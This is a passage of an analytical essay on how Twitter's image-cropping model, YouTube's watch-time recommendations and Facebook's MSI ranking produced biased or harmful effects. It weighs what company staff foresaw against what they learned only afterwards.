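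The original test was too small to detect differences like these reliably. A crop that favours white faces 54% of the time would select them in about 108 of 200 trials, but about 115 are needed for statistical significance at the usual threshold. The test had roughly a one in five chance of detecting such a bias, and about a 60% chance of detecting the larger gap between women and men. Twitter could reasonably have concluded only that the crop had no very large bias on the images tested.

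### How a small lead became a whole crop

The cropping rule magnified small differences in the model's scores. Suppose two people in a photograph scored 0.51 and 0.49, and 1,000 users posted it. Because the software always chose the highest score, all 1,000 previews would have shown the first person and none the second. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores would have shown the first person about 510 times and the second about 490 times.

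Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the input that gives a function its highest value. They expect it to matter most for widely shared pictures, because a large audience sees the same person left out. They didn't measure how large the bias is.

The rule was a design choice, but the uneven scores may have come partly from the eye-tracking data, which Yee and colleagues did not check for bias. They suspected that the model scored high-contrast areas higher, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pairs, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. The user whose 92 trials favoured Black faces had used plain white backgrounds. A team that tested only one kind of background could have been wrong about the direction of the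 bias.

Users had also complained that crops focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each gender and found that at most three crops per group missed the head, usually because they focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. They still considered such crops harmful, since viewers see only a woman's body and don't know the reason for the crop. In an earlier example, the crop had shown men's heads but women's chests. Very few other users had joined in testing it, according to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021). What a company learns from its users therefore depends partly on which complaints attract attention.

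Choosing crops at random, instead of always using the highest-scoring point, would have reduced argmax bias, but the same picture could then have been cropped differently each time. Averaging the highest-scoring points could have centred the crop on the empty space between two people. Yee and colleagues concluded that even selecting every group at equal rates wouldn't be enough, because a model can't understand what a picture means to the person posting it. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photographs of standard shapes in full to all users, explaining that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". It later released the code and invited the public to look for other biases.

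Twitter admitted in 2020 that it should have done more to anticipate the harm when it designed its image-cropping system. It removed the crop only about eight months after users shared examples of the problem. Repairing a feed is much harder. When Twitter's researchers found that its ranking amplified the political right, they couldn't explain why, and the company had no comparable remedy.

### YouTube and watch time

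When YouTube switched its recommendations from clicks to watch time in 2012, staff considered how people might exploit the new objective. In its announcement, YouTube told video makers that making their videos shorter or longer would not necessarily help. It reasoned that people who watched more were probably happier with what they found, and that longer viewing would bring its partners more revenue. The announcement did not discuss whether conspiracy theories or extreme opinions might also keep people watching.

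The change immediately reduced views by 20%. According to Business Insider, Cristos Goodrow, who worked on it, later recalled alternating between pride and panic until data showed that as many people were visiting as before. The worry he recalled was about traffic, which fits Stinson's view that the team may not have expected radicalisation. However, a company would hardly mention such a risk in a public announcement, even if someone had raised it.

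There is more evidence of later warnings. In April 2019, Bloomberg published an investigation of YouTube based on interviews with more than twenty current and former employees. According to The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement*, scores of people had raised concerns about false and toxic videos, and the usual answer was "Don't rock the boat". Business Insider's *YouTube reportedly ignored employee warnings of 'bad virality'* (2019) adds that executives were pursuing a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. Android Authority's *YouTube execs reportedly ignored employee warnings about toxic videos* (2019) recounts that one employee proposed a remedy before leaving in 2016, which YouTube rejected before announcing something similar in 2019. All three articles relay Bloomberg's investigation, so they count as one source, and the investigation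 relied heavily on people's memories.

In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. By June, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by over 50%, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. By December, the company had made more than 30 changes to reduce these recommendations, according to its post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*.

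Such quick results suggest that YouTube could have acted sooner, but the task was not simple. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) quotes a video analysis expert who said that software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied that it happened. YouTube had to train its system on the judgements of human evaluators.

YouTube disputes that its objective favoured tabloid or borderline videos. When it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, and it says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. But a personalised system can recommend a flat-earth video to the few people who will watch for hours, even if the average viewer would not. And if demoting bad videos didn't reduce watch time, YouTube had less reason to delay demoting them.

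YouTube did act on some problems. In 2011, it stopped recommending videos that it had classified as racy or violent. It demoted tabloid material in 2015 and says it refocused its recommendations on satisfaction in 2016. By 2019, it was also using a measure called "quality watch time", although it was still deciding what "quality" meant.

Measures of satisfaction also have a predictable weakness, because viewers who seek out an extreme channel tend to approve of it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over thirty times as many likes as dislikes.

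### Sorting the cases

| Group | Effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff warned before launch | Facebook's reaction weight favoured controversial posts | Clear about the warning, uncertain about its timing |
| Tested and missed | Twitter's crops favoured white people and women | Strong, since Twitter described both tests |
| Learned afterwards | Facebook's MSI rewarded hostile posts | Strong on what staff reported, weaker on how much MSI caused |
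| Learned afterwards | YouTube recommended borderline videos | Moderate, since the warnings come mainly from one investigation |
| Intended | Publishers lost reach on Facebook, and paying accounts gained it on X | Strong, from public statements and published code |

Staff may often foresee problems even though few clear warnings from before launch have become public. If managers drop a design because engineers object to it, the public never sees any harm and nobody has a reason to leak the objection. The cases that become public are therefore mostly those in which staff didn't foresee the problem or managers overruled them.

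Companies mostly learned about the effects of their moderation systems after introducing them. Facebook's researchers documented the uneven results of its race-blind hate-speech rules, and executives changed only part of the system. The files leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, also include an internal warning that restrictions and demotions were disproportionately affecting posts about Palestine. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists the warning among 37 documents on ranking. Some staff had therefore noticed the problem well before BSR published its review in September 2022.

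Several of the remedies also deliberately favor some kinds of content over others. YouTube now promotes news videos that a model trained on human ratings scores as authoritative. That may be a good policy, but it could reduce the reach of a small channel with accurate reporting and no reputation.

### From documents to foresight

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then a Facebook vice president, called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some of the researchers' proposals would have done more harm than good. He added that it would be worrying if Facebook did no such research. His examples concern vaccines and well-being, and he doesn't address the specific findings about MSI.

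His point about selection is still a serious one. Suppose a company makes 100 changes to its ranking and ten cause harm. Staff warn about eight of the ten harmful changes, but also about 45 of the 90 harmless ones. A journalist who investigates the ten failures will find warnings in eight of them, which looks damning. But a manager reading all 53 warnings at the time could expect only eight to come true:

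8 / 53 ≈ 15%

Two of the 47 changes without a warning (about 4%) cause harm. A warning is therefore a good reason to check a change more carefully, but it doesn't mean the company knew the change would cause harm. To judge how well a company's staff predict harm, outsiders would also need to see the warnings about changes that proved harmless, but leaks seldom include those.

Facebook's employees also disagreed with one another. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", one employee answered "Probably", but argued that ranking let bad content spread further by encouraging people to add friends they barely knew. Colleagues objected in the comments. Quoting only the presentation or only the replies could make the company seem either well aware of the problem or confident that there was none.

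Hindsight also makes effects look more predictable than they were. In his guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan compares social media to traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. The effects depend on both the design and people's behaviour, so examining the design alone may not reveal them. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped MSI would bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for Facebook to understand how the change might backfire.

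This defence is strongest for the launch in January 2018 and weakens with each later finding. The researcher who wrote about outrage that November was describing data rather than predicting, and by April 2020 Zuckerberg was discussing a specific fix that staff had already tested. The dispute by then was about whether reducing the harm was worth the lost engagement. On the scale from intended to unforeseeable bias, keeping the wider downstream boost was reckless if the harm was serious and the loss of engagement was a poor reason to accept it. Stepanov's memo is good evidence that the discussion took place, but it gives only her account of Zuckerberg's reasons.

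Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, which is why the company had a team to find and limit the damage. That is a fair description of the problem, but it also means that Facebook expected some exploitation. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. That is true, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that MSI rewarded publishers and parties for being more hostile.
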